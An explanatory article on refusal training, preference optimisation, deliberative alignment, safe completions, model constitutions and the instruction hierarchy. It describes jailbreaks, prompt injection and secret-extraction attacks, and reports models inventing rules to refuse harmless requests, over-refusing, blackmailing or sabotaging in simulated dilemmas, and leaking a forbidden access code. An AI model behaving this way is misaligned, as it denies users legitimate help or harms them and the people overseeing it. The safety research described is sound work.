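# Forbidding a language model's dangerous behaviours while keeping its capabilities: how it is done and how it fails

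## What it means to keep a capability and forbid its use

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous amount of text, using a learning algorithm that adjusts its weights to improve its predictions of the next token. The weights are the numbers that determine the model's output, and large models have billions of them. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but has not been trained as an assistant. Post-training then teaches it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests.

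A capability is anything a model can do if it tries, whether or not it normally does it. Developers don't choose pretraining data skill by skill, so a model trained on nearly everything acquires dangerous capabilities along with useful ones. The text that teaches it to write working software also teaches it to write malware, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this overlap as a source of new risk. Most developers leave such a capability in place and add a prohibition: a rule against a behaviour, which they either train into the weights or write into the model's instructions.

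### "Cannot" and "will not"

Suppose a language model has learned enough about locksmithing to explain why the right key lifts the pins in a door lock to exactly the right height, and its developer trains it, or tells it, not to help burglars. The model declines when someone asks how to get into a neighbour's house while the neighbour is on holiday, but gives a full explanation when an apprentice locksmith asks about the pins. It has the knowledge to help the burglar but *will not* use it for that. A different model, whose training text contained nothing about locks, *cannot* help either person. The burglar gets no useful answer from either model, so a count of declined requests is weak evidence about what a model is able to do.

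In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) extend a method psychologists use to measure ability so that it also covers what they call propensities, the things a language model tends to do. In the standard test model, the probability of success rises steadily with ability. For a propensity, they instead make success likely within a band and less likely on either side, since too much of a tendency can do as much damage as too little. They pushed six families of language models towards one extreme or the other of traits such as risk aversion, and found that capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone.

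Caution about harmful requests was not among the traits they tried, but it seems to have the same shape. With too little of it, the burglar gets help. Too much gives over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, show a small safety-tuned model declining the question "How can I smash my exam next week?" They blame repetitive training data. In one set of safety replies only 4.8% of the two-word sequences were distinct, against 20.5% in ordinary instruction data. As they raised the share of safety examples from zero to 40%, false refusals on a test of harmless questions went from 63% to 84%. (A model that starts at 63% with no safety examples at all presumably has some other problem too.)

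### How much later training can add

If post-training only selects among capabilities that a model acquired in pretraining, it can make the model refuse to do something but cannot make it unable to. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes roughly this view, arguing that later training cannot bring out a capability the model did not acquire in pretraining. The supporting evidence includes LIMA, a 2023 experiment in which 1,000 examples were enough to make a pretrained model suit users' preferences. On the other side, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since January 2025 improvements in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

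Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, offer a way to reconcile the two. They ask what a language model can produce within realistic limits on attempts and computation. Asking what it could produce in principle is useless, because it gives some tiny probability to almost any string of tokens. They call the set of things the model can produce within those limits its accessible support. Elicitation is training that makes things already in the set more or less likely, while creation is training that enlarges the set. Search, tool use or demonstrations from a stronger model can enlarge it, but training that stays close to the base model mostly cannot.

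Their formula for training of the second sort is worth a look, because it also describes what happens to a forbidden answer. Let p₀(y|x) be the probability that the base model gives reply y to prompt x, and let R(x,y) be the reward that training attaches to that reply. Training seeks a high average reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the base model. (KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and is zero when they are the same.) The best solution is

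q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the trained model is the base model with each reply scaled up or down according to its reward.

Suppose the burglar's question has only two possible replies, an explanation and a refusal, and the base model gives the explanation ten times as often. If training favours the refusal by a reward margin of 7β, the odds shift by a factor of e⁷, about 1,100, and the refusal becomes about 110 times as likely as the explanation. The probability of the explanation falls from about 91% to just under 1%, and no finite reward takes it to zero. This example is idealised, since a real model has countless possible replies, real training only approximates the best solution, and Li and Liu had gains in performance in mind rather than refusals. It still gives a fair first picture of why a model can be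 very unlikely to do something that it remains able to do.

### Where a restriction can sit

A developer can put a restriction in the model's weights, in its prompt, or outside the model altogether.

To put the rule in the weights, developers use safety-tuning, which is training after pretraining that teaches a model to decline some requests (a refusal) or redirect them. The rule is then present in every conversation, and deployers don't have to switch it on. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers struggle to specify the behaviour they want precisely enough for a model to show it reliably across real uses. Anyone who holds the weights can also train the model again, which may undo the safety-tuning.

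The developer, or a company deploying the model, can set rules for a conversation in the system prompt, which is text placed before the user's messages. A hardware shop might tell its chatbot to discuss the locks it sells but never to advise on opening one without a key. The shop can rewrite that rule in a minute. But the user's messages are also text and reach the model through the same channel, so developers also train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, an order of priority among instructions from the system prompt, the user and outside documents.

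A classifier is a separate and usually smaller model that screens requests or replies and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used such classifiers in a June 2026 release to detect potential misuse and stop the main model from responding. This method doesn't require changing the main model's weights. In the lock example, the main model might be able to give the burglar a good explanation, but the classifier would block it.

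Developers often use several of these at once, which Bengio and colleagues call defence-in-depth. Each layer misses some harmful requests, and developers hope that another layer will catch them.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) stress in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that refusal training and classifiers restrict a model's outputs but leave the capability intact. The same is true of a rule in a prompt. Capability removal aims instead to make the model unable to carry out the dangerous behaviour, by filtering its training data, by unlearning (further training meant to erase a skill), or by confining the skill to a module that developers can detach.

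### Why developers keep the capability

Developers keep dangerous capabilities mainly because the same knowledge serves people with opposite aims. A doctor treating an overdose and a poisoner both need to know which dose kills. Roland and colleagues point to the overlap between making vaccines and making biological weapons, and between defending computer systems and attacking them. They call this the dual-use dilemma, because a developer who withholds the capability also loses its benefits. Bengio and colleagues add a commercial reason, which is that strong coding ability is among the most valuable things a developer can sell and is also what an attacker would want.

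The wording of a request often does not settle whether a model should answer it. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* opens with a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user may be preparing for a holiday, doing a school project or building a bomb. If a model can only comply fully or refuse, either choice will be wrong for some of these users. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 to give as much help as it safely could. This approach requires the model to keep the capability, because a model without knowledge of how fireworks ignite could not give even a partial, cautious answer.

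The argument for keeping dual-use knowledge is stronger for some subjects than for others. Most programming knowledge is dual-use, so removing it would leave a model with little ability to program. If a narrow technique has very few legitimate users, little would be lost by removing it, and its being dual-use is a weaker reason to keep it.

Then there is cost. Roland and colleagues describe a gold standard in which developers train separate models, each on different data, for users with different needs. Five sets of capabilities would take five training runs and five models to keep in service. Developing one leading system from scratch already costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so one model with different rules for different customers is far cheaper. (Roland and colleagues propose detachable modules precisely to escape this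 bill.)

Rules are also easier to revise than training data, because a developer can edit a rule that is too strict but has to train the model on any material that was wrongly filtered out, possibly from scratch. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, is a classifier that reads a written policy each time it is used. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that a team can therefore change the policy without training a new classifier. Being able to revise rules easily matters most just after a release, when a developer knows least about how people will use the model and has reason to start strict and loosen the rules later.

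Finally, when a model keeps a capability but its use is restricted, the developer can lift the restriction for people who have earned some trust. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as one underlying model with different sets of restrictions. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for the less restricted version.

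### The first attempts

Two papers, published three months apart, set the pattern for this approach. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, December 2021) proposed that an assistant should be "helpful, honest, and harmless". Harmlessness included politely refusing to help with dangerous acts. The method was simple. Two Anthropic researchers wrote fourteen imaginary conversations between a person and a polite, accurate assistant, 4,600 words in all, and placed them before the user's input.

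None of the fourteen conversations in the prompt contained a refusal. The prompted models still often avoided harmful behaviour, and the larger ones did better on the team's harmlessness questions, apparently because they imitated the character that the conversations implied. This first restriction barely reduced the capabilities of large models. Small models became somewhat worse at programming with the prompt, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (weights) became slightly better.

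Askell and colleagues also moved the prompt's effect into the weights, using a method they named context distillation. They trained a copy of the model without the prompt to match the predictions that the original made with it, by minimising the KL divergence between the two. This worked about as well as the prompt on many of their tests, though human judges slightly preferred the prompted version. The researchers did not think prompting would be enough in the long run, partly because a model might merely imitate the manner of an honest expert from its training text.

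OpenAI's InstructGPT followed in March 2022. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) noted that predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They hired about 40 contractors to write model answers and rank GPT-3's outputs, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and used its scores as a reward to tune GPT-3. Contractors preferred the answers of a tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Tuning the largest version took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

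InstructGPT mostly did as the user asked, even where harm could follow, and Ouyang and colleagues considered this perhaps its greatest limitation. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when told to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. The tuning had preserved the capability for toxic text and made the model better at producing it on request. The team left training the model to refuse for later versions, and said this would be difficult because whether an output is harmful depends on where someone uses it.

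Later developers added the refusals, and users looked for ways around them. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its prohibitions forbid, and a universal jailbreak works on most forbidden requests in a domain. Researchers measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests that it gets the model to answer. In June 2026 Anthropic conceded that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and said it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. A model that was never trained on text about locks doesn't have this problem with burglars, because no prompt can draw out a capability it lacks.

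## How models are trained to refuse

To train a model to decline the burglar's question, a developer starts with examples. They collect harmful requests, write or generate a reply that declines each one, and mix these pairs with ordinary ones in which a harmless question gets a full answer. Training then adjusts the weights to make each example reply more probable, token by token, by minimising

−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

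where x is the request, yₜ is the t-th token of the reply, and π is the probability the model gives to that token. This is the same calculation as in pretraining, on a much smaller set of texts that all show an assistant behaving as the developer wants. Developers call it supervised fine-tuning.

The training loss is summed only over the tokens of the reply, which helps to explain the over-refusal that Liu and colleagues traced to repetitive training data. If most of the replies open with the same apology, the model mainly learns to produce that apology, however varied the harmful requests are.

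### Rewards, and a tie to the starting model

An example shows the model one good reply to a request, but not how much better that reply is than the alternatives. Reinforcement learning from preferences supplies this. As with InstructGPT, people (or another model) compare several replies to the same request, and a reward model learns to predict the comparisons. For safety, the comparisons follow a policy: a refusal beats an explanation when the burglar asks, and the explanation wins when the apprentice does. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. It looks for the model π that maximises

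E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E is the average over the replies y that π generates, r(x,y) is the reward, and π_ref is the starting model, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. The number β sets how strongly π is penalised for moving away from π_ref.

The KL penalty is meant to protect capabilities. A reward model is a rough imitation of people's judgements, learned from a narrow range of text. If training maximised its score alone, the model could drift towards odd text that the reward model scores too highly, and nothing would preserve abilities that the reward does not measure. With the penalty, moving away from the starting model improves the training objective only where it raises the reward. If every reply to a chemistry question earns the same score, the best solution leaves the starting probabilities for that question unchanged. In practice, one set of weights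 serves every prompt, so a change made for burglars can also affect answers about chemistry, and the penalty limits this only on the kinds of prompt that training includes.

Li and Liu's formula for the best solution takes a few lines to derive. For a single prompt, the objective is

Σ_y π(y|x) · [ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

Their solution, written with these symbols, is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

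where Z(x) again makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x). Substitute this for r in the objective, and π_ref cancels, leaving

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is smallest when π equals π*, so the objective is highest there.

As in the lock example, training can make a reply that the starting model could give rarer but never impossible, because an exponential is always positive. (The reverse also holds. A reply with zero probability at the start stays at zero, however high its reward.)

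Suppose that the starting model gives a harmful reply to a request 60% of the time and refuses 40% of the time. The odds of harm are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the reward for refusing is higher by 10β, the odds become 1.5 × e⁻¹⁰, which is about 0.00007, or one harmful reply in roughly 15,000. A single user would probably never see one, but a million such requests would produce about 68. If the developer doubled β without changing the rewards, the exponent would be −5 instead of −10, and the model would give the harmful reply about 1% of the time.

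The starting probabilities also matter a lot. If the starting model refuses this request only once in a million tries, a reward gap of 10β still leaves it giving the harmful reply about 98% of the time. This is one reason to begin with supervised examples, which make refusals common enough for a moderate reward to make them the usual reply. Another reason is that reinforcement learning works on replies the model itself produces, so it cannot reward a refusal the model never gives.

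### Preferences without a reward model

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is complicated and can be unstable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in 2023, skips the reward model by using the same algebra in the other direction. The reward is β log(π*/π_ref) plus a term, β log Z(x), that is the same for every reply to a given prompt. When someone compares two replies to one prompt, that shared term cancels, and the difference in reward depends only on probabilities that the developer can compute. For a refusal yˢ and a harmful reply yʰ, the loss is

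−log σ( β log[π(yˢ|x)/π_ref(yˢ|x)] − β log[π(yʰ|x)/π_ref(yʰ|x)] ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1+e⁻ᶻ) turns a difference in reward into the chance that a judge prefers the refusal. The loss is low when the refusal has gained on the harmful reply since training began.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that this is a poor way to teach refusal, because "gained on" is only relative. Let ρₛ and ρₕ be the factors by which the probabilities of the refusal and the harmful reply have changed. The size of each training step is then proportional to

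ρₕᵝ / (ρₛᵝ + ρₕᵝ).

The weight that training gives to a pair of replies, one a refusal and the other harmful, starts at one half and shrinks exponentially as the gap between them widens, whichever of the two has moved. Training can therefore make the harmful reply less likely and then almost stop before the refusal has become likely.

Suppose DPO training takes a model from 10% refusals, 50% harmful replies and 40% other replies to 5%, 0.05% and about 95%. With β at 0.5, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.04 and the training steps shrink to about a twelfth of their original size, but the model refuses half as often as before. The other replies might be harmless, garbled, or harmful in a way that no training pair covered. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar in practice. When a reply had already begun harmfully, their DPO-trained model gave a refusal an even lower probability than the original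 model did.

Their alternative, DOOR, uses a supervised term to raise the probability of the refusal, at a rate that does not shrink, and a separate term to lower the probability of the harmful reply. They also trained on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, because ordinary refusal training mostly affects a reply's first few tokens. A refined version, W-DOOR, gives extra weight to the tokens where a reply turns into a refusal, such as "cannot". The results below are for Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion weights. In the first attack, the attacker supplies the opening of the model's reply, and in the second, the harmful request builds up over a conversation. HellaSwag tests common-sense reasoning, and XSTest measures over-refusal with harmless questions that sound dangerous.

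| Training | Success of supplied-opening attack | Success of conversation attack | HellaSwag accuracy | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.7% | 52.1% | 57.7% | 40.9% |
| Supervised examples | 7.1% | 51.1% | 56.4% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 52.1% | 56.4% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 48.9% | 56.5% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 44.7% | 57.3% | 44.0% |

Training on plain supervised examples worked far better than DPO against supplied openings, so most of the gain seems to come from training the refusal directly. Nothing helped much against the conversation attack. Capability fell only slightly here, partly because ordinary helpful examples had 80% of the weight in the loss, but DPO lowered the HellaSwag score of a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, by almost six points.

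The most robust models were also those whose responses to harmful requests had moved furthest from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. Strongly constraining a model to stay close to the original protects its capabilities, but on harmful requests it also works against refusal.

DPO also does poorly when a harmful request contains no suspicious words. In *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Halloran (2026) used DPO and a safety-focused variant to train five open models to refuse innocent-looking attacks on software agents. None of the models refused more than 47% of the attacks.

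### Teaching the rules themselves

All of these methods train the model on judgements made under the developer's policy, without showing it the policy itself. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, was an early step towards training on the policy. Anthropic wrote a list of principles and had a model use them to criticise and rewrite its own replies. The model then compared pairs of replies by the same principles, and those comparisons replaced human labels of harmfulness. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) objects that even this method uses the principles only to produce labels, so the trained model must infer the rules from many examples.

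Deliberative alignment trains reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, on the text of the rules. OpenAI first trains such a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then puts the relevant policy in the system prompt alongside a request, and the model reasons about the policy and replies. A second model that has the policy filters out poor results. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer. Because the reasoning refers to the policy, the model learns to recall the rules without seeing them. Askell and colleagues' context distillation worked in much the same way. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards good answers, using a reward model that is also given the policy.

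The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) compares o1, which OpenAI trained this way, with the older GPT-4o. On a difficult set of forbidden requests, the share of safe replies rose from 71.3% with GPT-4o to 92% with o1. o1 also answered more of the harmless questions in XSTest, 94% compared with 92.4%. For requests that included images, the share of harmless ones answered rose from 48% to 96%, but the share of safe replies to harmful ones fell from 99% to 96%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, since o1 was also a different model that reasoned before it replied.

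A model trained to memorise rules can also recall them incorrectly. OpenAI ran a monitor over o1's reasoning on about 100,000 synthetic prompts and found 91 cases in which the model invented a policy and withheld information to comply with it. In one case, a user asked for help with a study plan for a university application. The model's reasoning went from admissions essays to academic cheating, and it refused after concluding that writing the plan would amount to "doping".

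The blogger thezvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, thought the results excellent for this narrow purpose but noted that the tests used jailbreaks designed for models that don't reason about policy, and that attackers would adapt. Some unsafe behaviour also survives the training, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes it to the base model. The formula for π* would lead us to expect this, because the trained model's probabilities include the starting model's probabilities as a factor.

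### Judging the reply instead of the request

A model trained to sort requests into good and bad relies heavily on their wording. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model with this kind of refusal training, answered a technical question in full but refused when asked for the same information in a slightly more suspicious tone. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to judging the reply instead of the request, a method it called safe completion.

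The supervised stage resembles deliberative alignment, but the model learns to choose among three kinds of reply. It can answer fully, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline while offering a reason and an alternative. In the reinforcement learning stage, one score s between 0 and 1 measures how well the reply keeps to the policy, and another, h, measures how helpful it is. A reply can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. The reward is their product,

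r = h · s.

Suppose that, for the burglar's question, full instructions score h = 1 and s = 0, a curt refusal scores h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a general account of why some locks are weak scores h = 0.6 and s = 1. The products are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the general account scores highest. If the developer had added the two scores instead, the full instructions would total 1, almost as much as the curt refusal's 1.1.

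OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to match. The test is now whether the reply would make a crime materially easier, rather than whether the user is seeking advice or instructions for one, so the model may describe in broad terms how car thieves work. But if a user announces an intention to blow up a building, the model should still decline to give even general information that it would give anyone else.

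To test the method, OpenAI trained two versions of a model resembling its o4-mini, identical except that one learned refusals and the other safe completions. It tried both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest, with a slight decline on openly malicious requests about wrongdoing. Its safe replies to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher for helpfulness than the refusal model's, on a scale from 1 to 4. Some of that gain arises because the scale gives any bare refusal the lowest mark.

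Human reviewers give better evidence because they didn't see OpenAI's policy or its rating scale. On 2,000 prompts, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. They also rated a third fewer of the safe-completion model's replies as clearly unsafe.

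The method seems to make unsafe replies less harmful as well as less frequent. OpenAI tested models on 620 prompts related to biological risks and graded the severity of the replies that broke its policy. It rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies as moderate or high severity, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. These two models differ in many ways besides safety training, but the controlled pair also showed a shift towards less severe replies.

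*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that also moves away from bare refusals, training models to explain why they decline and to suggest safer alternatives. Its own approach changes what users receive when a model declines a request, but not which requests it declines.

### Constitutions as training material

By 2026 both companies had published long documents about how their models should behave and had partly explained how they use these documents. Anthropic released a new constitution in January. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), the constitution favours reasoning from principles over rigid rules but keeps some absolute prohibitions, including one on help with biological weapons. Anthropic uses it directly in training, to generate data and to rank replies.

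*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic first trains the model on synthetic documents that discuss Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Anthropic then fine-tunes the model on conversations that show good reasoning, and finishes with reinforcement learning in varied settings. The documents come first because pretraining already teaches facts through documents, and in the team's tests they taught the constitution's contents better than chats with the same information.

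The team measured the effect with simulated dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. These dilemmas differ from harmful requests by users, so the figures apply to refusals only by analogy. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted a very similar temptation cut the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the replies also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient data was very different from the test and consisted of conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test. In another experiment, training on constitutional documents and stories together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Improvements of this kind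 lasted through reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues also investigated why Claude 4 had failed these tests. Nearly all of its harmlessness training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. They think that when the model had to act as an agent with tools, it fell back on what it had learned about AI systems in pretraining, much of it from science fiction. Adding tool definitions to the same chats made the model improve faster on the dilemmas, even though it had no use for the tools.

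OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec is written mainly for people and describes intended behaviour rather than how to train it. The Spec contains a small set of hard rules, mostly prohibitions, that neither users nor developers can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. OpenAI uses different techniques for different parts of the document and admits that its models don't yet follow all of it. Training can lag behind a new version of the text and can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations. OpenAI thinks deliberative alignment helps with this but doesn't fully solve it.

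In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 short conversations to test how closely models follow the Spec's text-only rules. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, o3 in 80%, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, was also the grader. These figures don't measure how well the prohibitions hold, because many of the tests concern tone or quality of work and the prompts are everyday ones that don't try to trick the model.

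### The cost in harmless requests

The most visible side effect of this training is over-refusal. When Liu and colleagues trained a small model only on safety examples, it refused 97% of harmless test questions. They then added a penalty that stops the model's internal activity from collapsing onto a few patterns, which cut false refusals by 35 percentage points. The model still rejected 98% of unsafe prompts.

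Large commercial models do much better, but they still refuse some harmless prompts. In OpenAI's 2024 tests, GPT-4o wrongly refused about 9% of the harmless prompts in the company's standard set, and o1 refused about 7%. On XSTest, o1 wrongly refused 6%, up from 2.4% for an earlier preview of the model.

There is only weak evidence for a fixed trade-off between safety and answering harmless requests. GPT-4o did worse than o1 on both harmful and harmless text requests. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the gain in robustness came in the first pass through the training data, and that further passes often reduced over-refusal without losing that gain. They suggest that a model needs the extra training to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. However, W-DOOR refused more on XSTest than the original model, perhaps because some of the supplied openings in its training data were not harmful.

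A developer can also penalise over-refusal directly. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a second language model reads the reply to a harmless prompt and gives it a refusal score from 0 to 10, and the reward is 1 − score/10. Outright refusals raise the score, as do unrequested warnings, moralising, and referrals to a professional that contain no answer. Someone has to establish beforehand that each prompt is harmless, which is easy for a question about smashing an exam and much harder for a question about locks.

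## Rules written in the system prompt

Safety-tuning changes a model's weights. A rule in the system prompt leaves them alone and changes what the model reads. When the hardware shop tells its chatbot never to advise on opening a lock without a key, it places a string of tokens s in front of the customer's message u, and the model draws its reply from

π(y | s, u)

instead of π(y | u). If the shop deletes the rule, the chatbot goes straight back to its earlier behaviour, because π itself never changed.

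The software around the model adds markers to show which text comes from the shop, the customer or a tool such as a web search. But the markers are tokens too, and the model receives everything in a single stream. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases, where a programmer can pass in a customer's input in a way that guarantees it will never be run as a command. A language model offers no such guarantee, because all it does with any text is predict the next token. The model puts the shop's rule above the customer's message only to the extent that it has been trained to.

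### An order of priority

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, April 2024) argued that developers had mostly neglected to train models to put the system prompt above other text. According to the paper, models often gave a developer's system prompt the same priority as text from users and strangers. This left them open to users who told them to drop their rules, and to prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction in a web page or email that the model will read.

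The remedy was the instruction hierarchy. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes it from ordinary instruction following, which concerns whether a model does what a given instruction asks. The hierarchy concerns which instruction wins when two of them conflict. A common version of the order is

system > user > history > tool output,

where history means the earlier turns of the conversation, and tool output is whatever comes back from a search, a program or a document. OpenAI now puts a separate level for application developers between system and user.

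Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give an exact definition. Start with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and go down the order. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions at level i, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

The shop's rule first removes every reply that explains how to open a lock without a key. If the customer asks for an answer in Spanish, many of the remaining replies are in Spanish, so the model should give one of those. If the customer asks how to open a neighbour's door, none of the remaining replies explains how, so the request has no effect. The adjustable defaults in the Model Spec work the same way. OpenAI ranks its policy against abuse below the user's request, so a user who asks for a roast should generally get one.

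Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them at different levels of the instruction hierarchy. The model learned to reply as if the whole request had come at the top level. For conflicting instructions, it learned to reply as if it had never seen the lower-level instruction. If a developer asks for a translation and the text contains an order, the trained model translates the order instead of following it.

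Training the model on the hierarchy improved its resistance to attacks by up to 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. Describing the hierarchy in the system prompt, without the training, was far less effective. However, the trained model refused more harmless messages that were written to look like attacks.

OpenAI's newer method uses reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues wrote simple high-priority rules that a short program can check, such as a word the reply must contain or a PIN it must not reveal. A second model searched for user messages that would make GPT-5-Mini break these rules, and GPT-5-Mini was rewarded for following them. Because a program checked the replies, neither model could gain by fooling a judge. Across 16 tests, the share of replies that followed the higher-priority rule rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

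None of these rules concerned dangerous requests, but training on them also made the model handle such requests more safely. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe replies fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model stayed helpful. Its scores in science and mathematics did not fall, but its win rate against o1 in chat comparisons fell slightly, from 71% to 66%.

Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack the models and usually offered a $510 bounty, shared among those who succeeded. The attackers got the original model to break its rules in 36.2% of tasks and the retrained model in 11.7%, or 7.1% when a second check screened the replies. An attacking model that kept training against the finished retrained model became steadily more successful.

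### How much weight the system prompt gets

Models without such training can give a system prompt little weight. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on pairs of opposed but harmless rules, such as replying in JSON (a data format) or in plain prose. Every model followed each rule at least 94% of the time when given that rule alone. When the system prompt contained one rule and the user's message contained the other, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% in Llama-3.1-8B to 96% in the highest-scoring model.

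They also put both rules in the user's message to measure the effect of the system prompt itself. Putting a rule in the system prompt made three models more likely to follow it over the other rule and three less likely, including both Llama models. It made almost no difference in the other two. One of those two, Gemma-3-27B, has no separate system role, and its software pastes the system text into the user's turn.

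A model that appears to defer to an instruction's authority may be responding partly to its position. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) kept the wording of conflicting instructions fixed and varied where they appeared, over nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open models. When two conflicting instructions shared one message, the models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time. When each instruction had its own message, they followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time.

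Every Qwen model tested usually failed to follow a policy placed first, in the system message, when later messages conflicted with it. The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had trained on the instruction hierarchy, usually followed the policy. But on tasks that involved tools or writing files, even they followed it less often in the system message than in a user message labelled as coming from the operator. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that writing style can also outweigh the role markers inside a model.

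A deployer may not notice any of this. Laddha and colleagues found that at most 2.9% of the replies that picked a side in a two-way conflict mentioned the conflict or hedged.

More levels of privilege make the task harder. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) describes ManyIH-Bench, a set of 853 tasks with up to 12 levels. GPT-5.4, which scores above 99% on tests with two levels, scored 39.5% on it, and the best of the ten models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 42.7%. The shop's chatbot needs only two or three levels, but a software agent that reads a company's databases, takes instructions from other agents and searches the web could easily need more.

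### Where reasoning models lose the rule

Researchers can search a reasoning model's chain of thought for the step where it failed to apply a rule. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, divide the handling of instructions into three stages. The model has to find the relevant instructions, decide which one takes priority, and write a reply that fits the decision. They tested conflicts between a system prompt and a user's message, with up to eight harmless exchanges inserted between the two, and classified each failure by the first stage that went wrong.

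Failures generally increased as the conversation grew. On rules about format and wording, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at first mostly ranked the instructions wrongly, but in longer conversations its reasoning more and more often left out the system prompt's rule altogether. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a different weakness. In tests involving secrets, its failures came mostly at the last stage, after the reasoning had reached the right decision. In one of the study's examples of this kind of failure, the system prompt forbade revealing an access code and the user asked for the instructions rewritten as pseudocode. The reasoning noted that the reply must not contain the code, and the reply contained it. (Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what a model computes, as Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge, so these labels are approximate.)

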